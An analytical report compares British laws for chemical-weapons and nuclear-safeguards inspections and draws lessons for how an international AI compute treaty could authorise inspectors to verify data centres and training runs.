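| Type of site | Inspections in 2025 | Total since 1997 |
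|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 | 23 |
| Schedule 2 | 0 | 48 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Discrete organic chemicals | 3 | 93 |
| Old chemical weapons | 1 | 25 |
| Former weapons production facilities | 0 | 30 |
| All | 5 | 227 |

These totals average about eight inspections a year, with a peak of 12 in both 1998 and 2012. In the first year, eight of the ten inspections were at former weapons production facilities, which the OPCW stopped checking in 2014. It first inspected a British discrete organic chemical plant in 2003, and these general-purpose plants now receive more visits than any other type of site. This is encouraging for AI because it shows that an inspection system designed around weapons can adapt to ordinary industry.

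British plants making discrete organic chemicals are rarely inspected. They received 40 inspections over the ten years to 2025, while an average of 77 organisations a year declared such plants. If each organisation had one eligible plant, inspectors would visit a typical plant about once every 19 years. The UKNA estimates that inspectors visit Schedule 1 sites every two to three years and Schedule 2 sites every three to four.

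A visit every 19 years may be enough to deter a chemical company from converting a large plant to weapons production, since conversion leaves physical evidence and the company can't predict when inspectors will come. The same rate would be almost useless for a data centre, whose owner might replace all the chips several times between visits. Even inspections at the Schedule 2 rate would miss most month-long training runs. An AI treaty would therefore need far more frequent visits, or equipment that monitored data centres between visits.

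Inspections sometimes include sampling as well as record checks. In both 2024 and 2025 this happened at one British plant making discrete organic chemicals. The company's staff take the samples while inspectors watch, and the analysis normally happens on site. The team brings its own equipment and usually two extra inspectors, and needs about 20 square metres of laboratory space. It mainly tests whether the samples contain any chemicals on the Convention's schedules.

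The closest equivalent for AI is to repeat a short segment of a training run and see whether the result matches the developer's records. Company staff could do this under observation, as they do with samples. However, this check would only test what the developer had declared, while a chemical sample can reveal something the company never declared, so inspectors would still need to find out what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

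### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

In the Convention's nearly 30 years, no state has requested a challenge inspection, according to Baker and colleagues' survey of verification methods and the UKNA's guide. The OPCW's members asked it in 2003 to stay ready for one, and it was still reporting on its preparations in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Britain has also held practice inspections with the OPCW.

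The threat of an inspection may deter some countries from cheating, but deterrence can't explain why no government requested an inspection of Syria. From 2014 there were new reports of chemical attacks there, and other governments doubted that Syria had declared all its weapons, so they had good reason to request one.

Trapp, who advised the Convention's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, cautiously suggests that governments feared the political risks. Nobody had used the procedure before, and a failed inspection could have damaged it. This is one expert's reading, but it could also explain why no government used a special procedure that the Executive Council agreed for Syria in 2013. Under that procedure, any member could name a suspicious Syrian site for inspection, and the Council could not block it.

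The procedure also gives governments reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. The accusing state must name a location and explain its suspicions, which could expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the weapons have been moved, the accused state can claim to be innocent. The Executive Council then considers whether the accuser abused its rights and should pay some of the costs.

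The OPCW's Director-General sent two investigative teams to Syria with the Syrian government's consent, rather than through a challenge inspection. This got investigators into the country, but their terms depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. Trapp thinks this made the teams more vulnerable to accusations of bias. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that states should have requested a challenge inspection after the attack on Douma in April 2018. The Arms Control Association (2021) has also urged the Convention's members to set a precedent.

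Britain faced a similar choice after the Novichok attack in Salisbury in 2018. It opened a criminal investigation, demanded an explanation from Russia outside the Convention's clarification procedure, and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison. It did not request a challenge inspection, which would have required it to name a site in Russia where inspectors might find evidence.

The Salisbury case also shows a gap in the 1996 Act. The OPCW experts came to give technical assistance, which is not one of the three kinds of inspection that section 25 covers. This probably caused no difficulty, since the government had invited them and the police controlled the contaminated sites. But if they had needed to enter a private warehouse against the owner's wishes, the Secretary of State could not have used section 25. The OPCW has often responded to crises with improvised visits. An AI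 Act could allow for these by also covering any other visit that the government agrees with the treaty organisation.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends challenge inspections of data centres that may have exceeded a limit on computing. Experience with chemical weapons suggests that such inspections might never happen if one government has to make the accusation publicly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic inspections after certain anomalies, which would reduce this problem. A majority vote, as in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, would share the political responsibility but make each inspection easier to block.

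Britain would still have to legislate for challenge inspections if a treaty included them, but nobody would know whether the law worked under pressure until someone requested an inspection. Regular exercises at real data centres, with the companies' cooperation, would be the best substitute for a real request.

### The test ban Act

The *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* uses almost the same text as the 1996 Act. Section 4 defines the terms, section 5 lets the Secretary of State issue an authorisation, and section 6 lets the occupier ask for a copy and the Secretary of State vary the area. As in the 1996 Act, inspectors have the rights set out in the treaty.

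The differences mostly reflect the kind of inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no routine inspections, so an authorisation under the 1998 Act does not have to specify the type of inspection. It must name every British representative who accompanies the inspectors, whereas the 1996 Act requires only the name of the person in charge. The 1998 Act also omits the words about maintaining instruments, since inspectors would be looking for evidence of a single explosion and would take their equipment home afterwards.

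The treaty allows an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, about two-thirds the size of Greater London, so one authorisation could cover thousands of homes, farms and businesses. The phrase "specified area" can describe one factory or half a county, as long as the treaty allows inspectors to search there.

None of these provisions has taken effect. Under section 15, the Act comes into force on a day that the Secretary of State chooses by order, and no Secretary of State has made that order. A minister could make it at any time, but there would be no inspections to authorise because the treaty is not in force. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

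The Act was still useful to Britain. It became law on 18 March 1998, and Britain ratified the treaty less than three weeks later, knowing it could admit inspectors if the treaty ever took effect. Britain and France were the first two nuclear-armed states to ratify.

The nuclear test ban Act's commencement clause is a less helpful model. It requires the whole Act to come into force on a single day, so ministers can't bring in the ban on nuclear explosions without the inspection clauses. Parliament partly solved this problem in 2001 by creating a separate offence of causing a nuclear weapon explosion, which took effect without the treaty being in force.

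### Whether to legislate early or wait

The main argument for legislating early on AI is that legislating later can delay inspections after a treaty has begun. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing Act until October 1998. Scher and colleagues cite that Act as a precedent for AI, but Trapp lists the delay in passing it, and the late American industry declaration that resulted, among the Convention's early compliance problems. Nearly a third of all members' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. In 2013, 97 members still had to adopt the measures needed to implement the Convention fully. Such delays would be more damaging for AI, because developers could train several generations of models before inspections began.

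But Parliament can't give inspectors "the rights in the annex" until negotiators have written an annex. The 1996 Act came more than three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and the 1998 Act came 18 months after states adopted the test ban treaty. If Parliament legislated for AI inspectors now, it would have to guess what the treaty would say or let ministers name the treaty later. Letting ministers name it later would be quicker, but MPs would be approving powers of entry without knowing what they were.

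An unused Act also becomes outdated. The 1998 Act contains amendments to three armed forces discipline Acts that Parliament has since replaced. Such errors are easy to correct, but an AI Act's definition of an AI chip or a large training run might be obsolete before the treaty came into force, which would be more serious.

Parliament should probably legislate in two stages. It could soon pass the reporting duties, record-keeping rules and powers for a British regulator, which would be useful even without a treaty. It could add the authorisation for international inspectors once negotiators had agreed the inspectors' powers, and before Britain ratified the treaty. Whichever course Parliament chose, the Act should let ministers bring different parts into force on different days.

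One weakness of this approach is that the second Act might have to compete for parliamentary time. As a compromise, the first Act could include a skeleton authorisation that ministers could use only after both Houses had approved the treaty's inspection rules. This would save time without asking Parliament to approve the inspectors' powers before seeing them.

### What counts as the area

An authorisation covers a place, but a training run can use several buildings at once. Suppose a developer trains a model on chips in Slough, Cardiff and Dublin. British ministers could authorise the inspections in Slough and Cardiff, perhaps in a single document, since a singular word in a British statute normally includes the plural. Only Ireland could authorise the inspection in Dublin.

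Timing would be harder to arrange than the document. If inspectors gave notice in Slough first, the developer could delete the evidence in the other two cities. The treaty would need to allow simultaneous notices, and the countries would need to issue their authorisations on the same schedule. Scher and colleagues would reduce the number of sites by requiring owners to bring almost all AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. They expect this to be easy to verify for large data centres, whose locations intelligence agencies probably already know.

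The power to vary the area would be useful if logs in Slough showed that the developer had also used chips in Leeds, because the Secretary of State could add the Leeds site during the inspection. Section 25 sets no limit on how far the new area can be from the old one. But inspectors can use only the rights that the treaty gives them, and the Convention's challenge procedure is written for a single site with a perimeter. An AI treaty would have to let inspectors follow a computation from one site to the next.

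Remote access causes a different problem. Section 25 authorises inspectors to act "within the specified area", and it is unclear whether that covers an inspector in the Slough data centre who asks an engineer to open a log stored in Dublin. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 has better wording. It lets police officers who are lawfully on premises require electronic information that is "accessible from the premises", wherever it is stored. An AI Act could adopt the same rule, although Irish law might still restrict what the company could hand over.

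If the inspectors stayed in The Hague and examined the logs over a secure connection, they would not need a right of entry. The government would instead need a power to make the company give them access, similar to Ofcom's power to watch a test remotely.

A specified area can also be too large. Dozens of companies may rent space in one data centre, and an authorisation for the whole building would cover equipment belonging to all of them. For AI, the authorisation should therefore identify the computing cluster, customer account or training run that inspectors want to examine, as well as the building. Inspectors could then examine records of the run held by the landlord, the cloud company and the developer without gaining access to unrelated customers' work.

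### Whether "may" should become "must"

The Convention requires Britain to permit a challenge inspection unless the Executive Council stops it. But under the 1996 Act, as under the 1991 Act, the Secretary of State "may" authorise the inspection and has no express duty to do so.

This discretion has limits. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords held that ministers must use such powers to promote the purposes of the Act that created them. Section 25 stops anyone from asking a court to halt an inspection, but it does not prevent a legal challenge to a refusal to authorise one. It is hard to see who would bring that challenge, though. The company would be glad to avoid the inspection, and the OPCW would be more likely to complain to the British government than to sue it. Even a successful case would probably come too late to preserve the evidence.

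There are reasonable arguments for leaving ministers some choice. They may need to check that a notice is genuine or keep inspectors away from a fire. They might also worry that a hostile state would request an inspection to learn about British military AI. The Convention's safeguard against abusive requests is weak, because 31 governments have to vote against an inspection within 12 hours to block it.

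However, an AI treaty could deal with these risks by limiting what inspectors see at military sites or making it easier to reject an abusive request. If ministers can also refuse for reasons of their own, other countries have less reason to trust that Britain will admit inspectors when the results might be embarrassing. Britain would have the same doubts about a foreign government with a similar law.

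An AI Act should therefore say that the minister "must" authorise a routine inspection if the notice is genuine and names inspectors whom Britain has already accepted. The same duty should apply to challenge inspections, except where the treaty allows refusal or life is in immediate danger. The Act should also set a deadline of a few hours for authorisation, because a minister could defeat an inspection by delaying it for a week without refusing it. The Act could require a minister who did refuse to explain why in a statement to Parliament.

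## Standing rights of entry: the nuclear safeguards Acts

Parliament can give inspectors the right of entry directly, so that a minister cannot delay or refuse authorisation. It has done this for IAEA inspectors since 1978, although the treaties still limit where inspectors can go and how much warning they must give.

### Entry to declared facilities under the 1978 Act

Section 2 of the *Nuclear Safeguards and Electricity (Finance) Act 1978* covers ordinary safeguards inspections. A designated inspector "may enter any facility or part thereof" and do anything reasonably required to inspect it or check its design. Facilities include reactors, fuel plants, separate stores and any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. This unit gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. One effective kilogram is equivalent to one kilogram of plutonium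 or 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel.

Inspectors can use this right only as Britain's safeguards agreement with the IAEA allows. That agreement, published in the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), gives much narrower access than "any facility" suggests. On a routine inspection, inspectors have access only to the plant's records and agreed "strategic points". They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere.

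Inspectors can't operate the plant or give orders to its staff, but they can ask the operator to carry out an operation. Under the 1978 Act, an operator who refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. AI inspectors would need a similar provision if they had to ask a developer to repeat part of a training run.

The agreement also lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice. The 1978 Act requires notice only where the agreement does, so these visits are lawful too. Authorising each visit separately would hardly work for these inspections, since a minister can't approve a visit the government doesn't know about.

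The Act does not give the occupier a right to see a document at the gate. If a court later has to decide whether a visitor was a designated inspector, a certificate from the ONR settles the question. But that certificate does little to help a security guard at a data centre, where a spy might pose as an inspector to steal model weights. An AI Act should require inspectors to carry identification that the guard can check with the national authority at any hour.

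### Wider access under the 2000 Act

Ordinary inspections concentrate on declared nuclear material, which is partly why they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. The IAEA's members responded by creating the Additional Protocol. Section 5 of the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 gave inspectors a standing right to enter the additional places that Britain's protocol allows them to visit. These include decommissioned plants, certain research sites and factories that make specialised nuclear equipment. The IAEA can also name other locations where it wants to take samples of air, water or soil.

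The current text, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), normally requires the IAEA to give at least 24 hours' written notice and explain why it wants access. If inspectors are already visiting the site for another purpose, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during normal working hours unless Britain agrees otherwise. British officials can accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

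Britain's protocol is weaker than the version for countries without nuclear weapons. It mainly covers British work that involves other countries, because Britain already has nuclear weapons and the IAEA isn't trying to find out whether it is secretly building them. For example, inspectors can take samples at an undeclared British site only if this would help to detect secret activity in a country without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would probably need broader access. Section 5 could still be a model for the Act implementing that treaty, because it refers to the rights in the protocol and would work equally well with a stronger treaty.

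Section 5(3) restricts inspectors' use of new technology. The protocol lists what inspectors may do at each kind of site, such as taking samples and using radiation detectors. It also allows "other objective measures" once the IAEA's Board has agreed to their use and the agency has consulted Britain. Under section 5(3), inspectors can use one of these measures in Britain only if the Secretary of State has specified it in an order. The Secretary of State must consult the ONR first, unless the ONR proposed the order.

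The 1978 Act does not have this restriction, although the safeguards agreement contains a similar phrase about "other objective methods". A new instrument could therefore be lawful on a routine inspection but unlawful on an Additional Protocol visit to the same building.

The need for a ministerial order would matter more for AI, because engineers are still developing many of the tools inspectors would use. Ministers would have good reason to examine a new network recorder before a treaty body installed it beside valuable model weights. But they could also block an approved device indefinitely by not making an order.

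The protocol has a better rule for approving inspectors. If the IAEA proposes a new inspector and Britain does not object within three months, Britain is taken to have accepted that person. An AI Act could apply the same rule to equipment, letting inspectors use a device if ministers had not objected on security grounds within, say, 60 days.

### Voluntary inspection and the defence exclusion

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require nuclear-weapon states such as Britain to accept safeguards (UK government, *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Safeguards Agreements with the IAEA*, 2018). Britain was the first of these states to accept them voluntarily, under an agreement that took effect in August 1978 (*BREXATOM*, 2019). All five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty now have voluntary agreements (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in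 2024*).

Britain wanted to reassure countries without nuclear weapons that safeguards would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage. A leading AI country could offer similar reassurance to persuade others to accept inspection.

Under its agreement with the IAEA, Britain gives the agency a list of civil facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect routinely. Britain can remove a facility from the list at any time for national security reasons, if it gives advance notice. It can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards, but must tell the IAEA. The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018* also exempts "anything done for defence purposes" from domestic safeguards regulations.

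These exclusions would be dangerous to copy into an AI treaty that set binding limits. Diverting plutonium from a civil store to a weapons factory means physically moving it, whereas a data centre can switch from commercial to military work in seconds without moving a chip. If the law excluded every computation done for defence, a developer with a military contract could describe a large training run as defence work. If it excluded every building used for defence, one small military customer could exempt an entire commercial data centre.

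It would be safer to exclude only military clusters that the government had declared in advance. The government would tell the treaty body how many chips each cluster contained, keep the cluster physically separate from commercial equipment, and report any chips that moved in or out. Inspectors could check the boundary without seeing the military work. But they would not know whether the cluster had broken a limit on training, so a treaty meant to limit military AI would need further checks.

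### What changed when Britain left Euratom

Until the end of 2020, most of the detailed rules for British nuclear operators came from a Euratom regulation that applied automatically in Britain. The European Commission enforced them.

The 2018 Act made the ONR responsible for ensuring that operators follow British safeguards regulations and that Britain complies with its international safeguards agreements. It also let ministers make regulations on record-keeping, information, inspection, monitoring, imports, exports and the design of facilities.

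Ministers used these powers to make *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, which require operators to describe the design of each facility, send the ONR a programme of planned activities, and keep accounts of their nuclear material. For these accounts, operators divide sites into "material balance areas", where they can measure what enters, what leaves and what remains. They report changes every month and carry out a physical stocktake every year, then explain any difference between the stocktake and the accounts.

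This method would suit AI chips quite well. A computing cluster could be one balance area, with an account of the chips that arrived, left or broke down. A second account could compare the cluster's available chip-hours with the hours its owner had logged. This second account would be harder to verify, because chip-hours leave no physical stock to count.

The 2019 regulations had several weaknesses, which ministers corrected in amendments that took effect in July 2026. Operators had 30 days to report a change in a facility's design, but Britain also had to report it to the IAEA within 30 days. An operator could therefore obey the law and still leave the ONR no time to check the information. Operators now have 23 days, which leaves the ONR a week.

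The regulations also let the ONR set special accounting rules for a particular facility, but did not make it an offence to break them. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026) describes the omission as an oversight. In the House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), Earl Russell asked why the gap had lasted seven years. The minister replied that closing it had required new regulations, which does little to explain the delay.

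An official review recommended changes in 2023, so even the final stage took three years. An AI regulator would need a faster way to change technical requirements, and the special rules for individual facilities are a useful precedent. The 2026 amendments let the ONR change or withdraw these rules itself by writing to the operator. An AI regulator with this power could decide where a data centre had to install monitoring equipment, and change its decision when the owner rebuilt the network.

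Britain kept Euratom's facility design questionnaire after leaving the organisation, and operators now have three years to switch to the IAEA's version. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes continuing discussions with the IAEA about why records at British sites differ from the accounts Britain submits. The differences arise when ONR converts domestic reports into the IAEA's format. An AI authority could avoid much of this work by adopting the treaty body's forms and units from the start.

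### How often nuclear inspectors visit

The IAEA carried out 31 inspections in Britain in 2025, according to the same ONR report. It had chosen only four facilities on two sites, so each received about eight visits on average, far more than a typical British chemical plant. Most British nuclear facilities received no IAEA inspections, though they still had to report to the ONR.

The ONR made 20 safeguards inspections of its own. It took no formal action after 18 and asked for improvements after the other two. It also checked accounts from 67 material balance areas and sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports, containing about 500,000 lines of data. Another 130 or so universities, research centres and small businesses hold modest amounts of nuclear material and can apply to report less often or in less detail. The ONR's safeguards report does not give the cost of this work or the number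 of staff.

The safeguards agreement limits how much time inspectors can spend at each facility. A reactor can receive up to 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the annual limit is 450 person-days or 30 times the square root of the number of effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant handling 10 tonnes of plutonium could therefore receive up to 3,000 person-days a year, the equivalent of ten full-time inspectors.

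An AI treaty could use a similar formula to stop inspection costs from rising as fast as the number of chips. If the formula counted thousands of H100s instead of effective kilograms and had no minimum, a site with 10,000 H100s could receive up to 95 person-days of inspection a year, and a site with 100,000 could receive up to 300. Ten times as many chips would therefore bring only about three times as much inspection. This would be sensible if equipment did most of the monitoring, but risky if inspectors had to examine each computation themselves.

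### Choosing between authorisations and standing rights

| | Authorisation, as for chemical weapons | Standing right, as for nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What makes entry lawful | A ministerial document for each inspection | The statute, once Britain has accepted the inspector |
| Where inspectors can go | The area specified in the document | Places that the safeguards agreement and protocol open to them |
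| Shortest notice | 12 hours before the team lands | None, for some routine inspections |
| How ministers keep control | By deciding whether to authorise each inspection | By rejecting inspectors, removing sites or withholding approval for some new methods |
| International inspections in 2025 | 5 | 31 |

A standing right is useful mainly because it permits surprise visits and prevents a minister from blocking an inspection because its timing is embarrassing. Saving paperwork is a weaker argument, since a government department could easily produce 31 authorisations a year. Ministers still have considerable control under a standing right, but they have to exercise most of it before inspectors arrive.

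A standing right is also better suited to equipment that stays on site. Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA can install seals and its own monitoring equipment where Britain has agreed. The Additional Protocol allows the equipment to send data to the agency without an inspector present. If the equipment breaks down, inspectors already have a legal right to return, subject to the treaty's notice rules. The 2000 Act makes it an offence to interfere with anything that inspectors place on a site under that Act, but the 1978 Act has no equally specific offence.

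AI would need continuous monitoring more than nuclear power does. Since July, nuclear operators have had to give 200 days' notice before changing a facility's type, for example from a fuel plant to a store. A data centre could switch from serving customers to training a model within minutes, so an advance-notice rule would be of little use without equipment to detect the change.

The nuclear rules on working hours would also be unsuitable for AI inspections. Suppose a network recorder at a data centre with 4,000 H100s failed at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and inspectors could not enter until 9 a.m. on Monday. In those 55 hours, the chips could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations at half speed, which is 40% of the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An AI treaty should let inspectors enter at any hour when monitoring fails, or require the operator to pause large computations until it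 resumes.

The main disadvantage of a standing right is that nobody independent of the inspectors has to consider whether a particular visit is justified. This matters less at a large declared data centre than at an undeclared site. An AI Act should therefore probably give inspectors a standing right to enter declared data centres above a certain size, and require them to get an authorisation for challenge inspections elsewhere.

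The standing right should expressly cover equipment that inspectors leave on site. Operators would have to supply it with electricity and a network connection, report faults quickly and not interfere with it.

### Which body should be the national authority

Britain has used two kinds of national authority: a team inside a government department for chemical weapons, and an independent regulator, the ONR, for the daily work of nuclear safeguards. The department remains involved in nuclear diplomacy. For example, it agreed with the IAEA that the agency would begin inspecting a plutonium store at Sellafield when a new treatment plant starts work in 2028.

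A departmental team is cheap to set up and close to the diplomats who negotiate with the treaty organisation. It works well enough for five chemical inspections a year. But the minister responsible for AI also wants companies to build data centres in Britain and might not welcome a dispute with a large investor. An independent regulator would find it easier to report unfavourable findings.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2019) shows that the ONR's independence from ministers is limited. Ministers appoint its chair, approve its chief executive and chief inspector, and approve its strategy and annual plan. They can direct it on how to carry out its functions and, in exceptional national security cases, on a particular regulatory decision. The department's list of the powers that ministers used in 2018–19 includes no such directions. An AI Act could require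 ministers to publish any direction, or at least show it in confidence to a parliamentary committee.

The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate to carry out inspections on technical grounds, because its staff already test frontier models. But it has no statutory powers, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes the AI industry. Companies might share less with the institute voluntarily if its staff could use what they learned to start enforcement action. Parliament could replace some of that cooperation with legal duties, but informal conversations with engineers would be harder to replace.

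Ofcom already has statutory powers and experience of enforcing rules against technology companies. It would also hold the register of large data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so one visit could cover cyber security and treaty compliance. The ONR's safeguards inspectors similarly work with colleagues responsible for safety and security. But Ofcom has little experience of arms control, and AI inspections would compete with its work on broadcasting, telecoms and online safety.

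A new body could have exactly the powers and staff it needed, but would take longer to create. Even the ONR, which existed before the 2018 Act and could adapt Euratom's rules, had about two and a half years between the Act and becoming safeguards regulator. Setting up an AI authority from scratch would probably take at least as long.

The best compromise may be to start with a separate unit inside Ofcom and make it independent later. The ONR followed a similar path, as some of its functions belonged to the Health and Safety Executive until 2014. The AI Security Institute could lend the unit technical advisers, as Porton Down does for chemical inspections, but it would not take enforcement decisions. A government department would still negotiate the treaty and decide which military clusters to exclude.

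The authority's powers should also reach British territories overseas if the treaty does. The government can extend the 1978 and 2000 Acts to the Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and the overseas territories, but only by making a separate order. Britain has obligations under a treaty that keeps Latin America and the Caribbean free of nuclear weapons, but the ONR reports that it currently has no legal power to provide safeguards assurances for the British territories there. An AI company could exploit a similar gap by putting its chips in one of these territories.

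### Who pays for inspections

Under the safeguards agreement, Britain and the IAEA each pay their own costs. The agency pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors request. It also reimburses unusually large expenses that result from its requests, but only if it agreed beforehand.

Nuclear operators in Britain pay fees to the ONR for safeguards work. The 2026 amendments added charges for some tasks, including changes to a facility's special accounting rules. Operators complained that they did not know how much they would have to pay, and the government replied that the tasks would be occasional and the charges minimal. Lord Moynihan told the Lords that the amendments as a whole would cost businesses about £200,000 to £300,000.

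Under the 2018 Act, ministers can also authorise or require the ONR to contribute to the cost of complying with safeguards regulations, and can limit these payments to particular circumstances. This is more flexible than a rule that operators or taxpayers must always pay.

For AI, large developers and cloud companies should probably pay for routine monitoring, because their activities make it necessary and its cost would be small compared with that of a frontier training run. The authority could charge them by the number of chips they control. A fixed formula would be better than negotiated fees, since a regulator that depended on a few large companies for its income might hesitate to offend them. Universities and small businesses could pay little or nothing.

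Challenge inspections need a different rule, because a company can't plan for the cost of having to stop its chips when another government suspects it of cheating. The British government should reimburse the company if inspectors find no breach and the company has cooperated. The government could then recover some of the money from the treaty body or the accusing state, if the treaty allowed this. Without this guarantee, companies would have a financial reason to resist even a well-founded request.

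### Keeping the Acts up to date with the treaties

The nuclear Acts deal with treaty changes in several ways, some much better suited to AI than others. The 1978 Act cites the articles of a specific agreement by number. When Britain replaced that agreement after leaving Euratom, many of the references became wrong. The provision on approving inspectors, for example, moved from Article 85 to Article 83. A wrong reference could leave an inspector without a clear right of entry.

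The 2018 Act therefore let ministers, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, amend the 1978 and 2000 Acts by regulation to match new agreements with the IAEA. Ministers used this power in the 2019 regulations, but Parliament had limited it to five years and it has now expired. If Britain renegotiated its safeguards agreement today, it would probably need another Act to correct the references. The Chemical Weapons Act is better in this respect because it gives ministers a lasting power to amend the Act when the Convention changes.

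The Additional Protocol has annexes listing the activities and equipment that Britain must report. The IAEA's Board can change these lists, and the changes take effect four months later. Under the 2000 Act, the new lists apply in Britain without any action by ministers. Changes to the rest of the protocol do not apply automatically.

The ONR's duties also change when the international agreements change, because the 2018 Act defines each agreement "as it has effect for the time being". Ministers choose which agreements the definition covers, with Parliament's approval. In 2020 they used *The European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) (Relevant International Agreements) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020* to add the EU withdrawal agreement.

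An AI Act could similarly let changes to the treaty body's list of reportable chips take effect in UK law automatically, after a few months' notice to the companies affected, since adding a chip would mostly create paperwork. A change that gave inspectors new powers of entry or made an existing activity criminal should need approval from both Houses. Ministers should keep the power to propose such changes for as long as Britain belongs to the treaty, because the rules are likely to need more amendments after the first five years than during them.

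## Protecting secrets during an inspection

Inspectors who enter a chemical plant to look for nerve agents may also learn how the company makes its medicines. British law and the treaties protect such secrets by limiting what inspectors see and by punishing people who reveal them. But international inspectors have diplomatic immunity, which makes them hard to punish, so a company's best protection is usually to control what they can see and take away. Such control would matter even more for AI, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the product itself.

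### Managed access

Managed access protects secrets through negotiated limits on what inspectors see, while still letting them check compliance. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists techniques the host government can use. The government can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's schedules. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

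In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors can't keep material that proves irrelevant, but their report must assess how much access they received. The host can ask the OPCW to keep confidential details out of the version of the report it circulates, though the OPCW makes the final decision.

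Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, which governs the IAEA's wider access, is much shorter and doesn't list techniques for managing access. It lets Britain ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to keep information about making nuclear weapons from spreading, or to meet safety and security rules.

The two Acts adopt these limits in different ways. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 expressly makes inspectors' access subject to any arrangements under Article 7. The 1996 Act has no such wording, but it gives inspectors only the rights in the verification annex, which include the limits in Part X. Neither Act lets the company insist on managed access, because the government negotiates it. If the escort forgets to ask for a restriction, or gives one up to avoid an argument, the company has no clear remedy. An AI Act should require the escort to request any protection the company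 reasonably wants, unless that protection would prevent the check.

Some of the techniques that protect secrets during chemical inspections would undermine the inspection of a data centre. Covering computers or logging them off makes sense at a chemical plant, where they are incidental to the inspection, but at a data centre they are what the inspectors have come to examine. An AI treaty that copied Part X could therefore let the host withhold the evidence.

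Random selection would work better, at least for large training runs. Suppose inspectors choose 10 of the 100 racks in a server hall at random. If the developer used half the racks for an illegal run, the inspectors would have a more than 99.9% chance of picking at least one of them, without inspecting the other 90 racks in the hall. If the developer used only five racks, the chance would fall to about 42%.

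### What British trials found

Britain began testing inspections of sensitive sites before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Over two years, the Ministry of Defence held six practice challenge inspections at government sites to see whether it could demonstrate compliance without revealing military secrets. Britain was the first country to do this, according to the minister's answer in Hansard, *HC Deb 29 November 1990 vol 181 c482W* (1990). It gave negotiators in Geneva its 25-page analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). The final treaty included managed access.

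Britain continued to practise for inspections after the Convention took effect. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1999 vol 334 c157W* (1999) records that inspectors and observers from the OPCW and other countries took part in a simulated challenge inspection at a British defence site in June 1999. By then Britain had also received 28 routine inspections, 19 of them at current or former defence sites. The minister described them all as successful, which suggests that foreign inspectors can visit sensitive places without a serious dispute, but is weaker evidence of how much they learned.

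A more revealing trial, in December 2010, concerned nuclear weapons. Britain and Norway staged a visit to an imaginary warhead store in a low-security building at a site run by the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes British warheads. British experts played an inexperienced host who put security first, and Norwegian experts played the inspectors. The host covered anything unrelated to the visit, kept the inspectors to marked walkways, and admitted four at a time for no more than 75 minutes. It supplied and operated all the equipment, kept the inspectors' notepads, and gave them photocopies of the pages it had cleared.

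The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2012) reports that the inspectors completed the visit but had little confidence in the results. They had no plans of the building and couldn't look into the adjoining areas, so they could not identify possible routes for secretly removing nuclear material. The inspectors and the host also disagreed about what "the facility" meant. The host counted the changing area as part of it, so putting on protective clothing used up inspection time.

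The organisers had deliberately made the host difficult, and inspectors had been more confident after earlier exercises with a cooperative host. The 2010 result is therefore closer to a worst case than to what a typical inspection would produce. But an AI company could behave much the same way, following every rule while volunteering no information.

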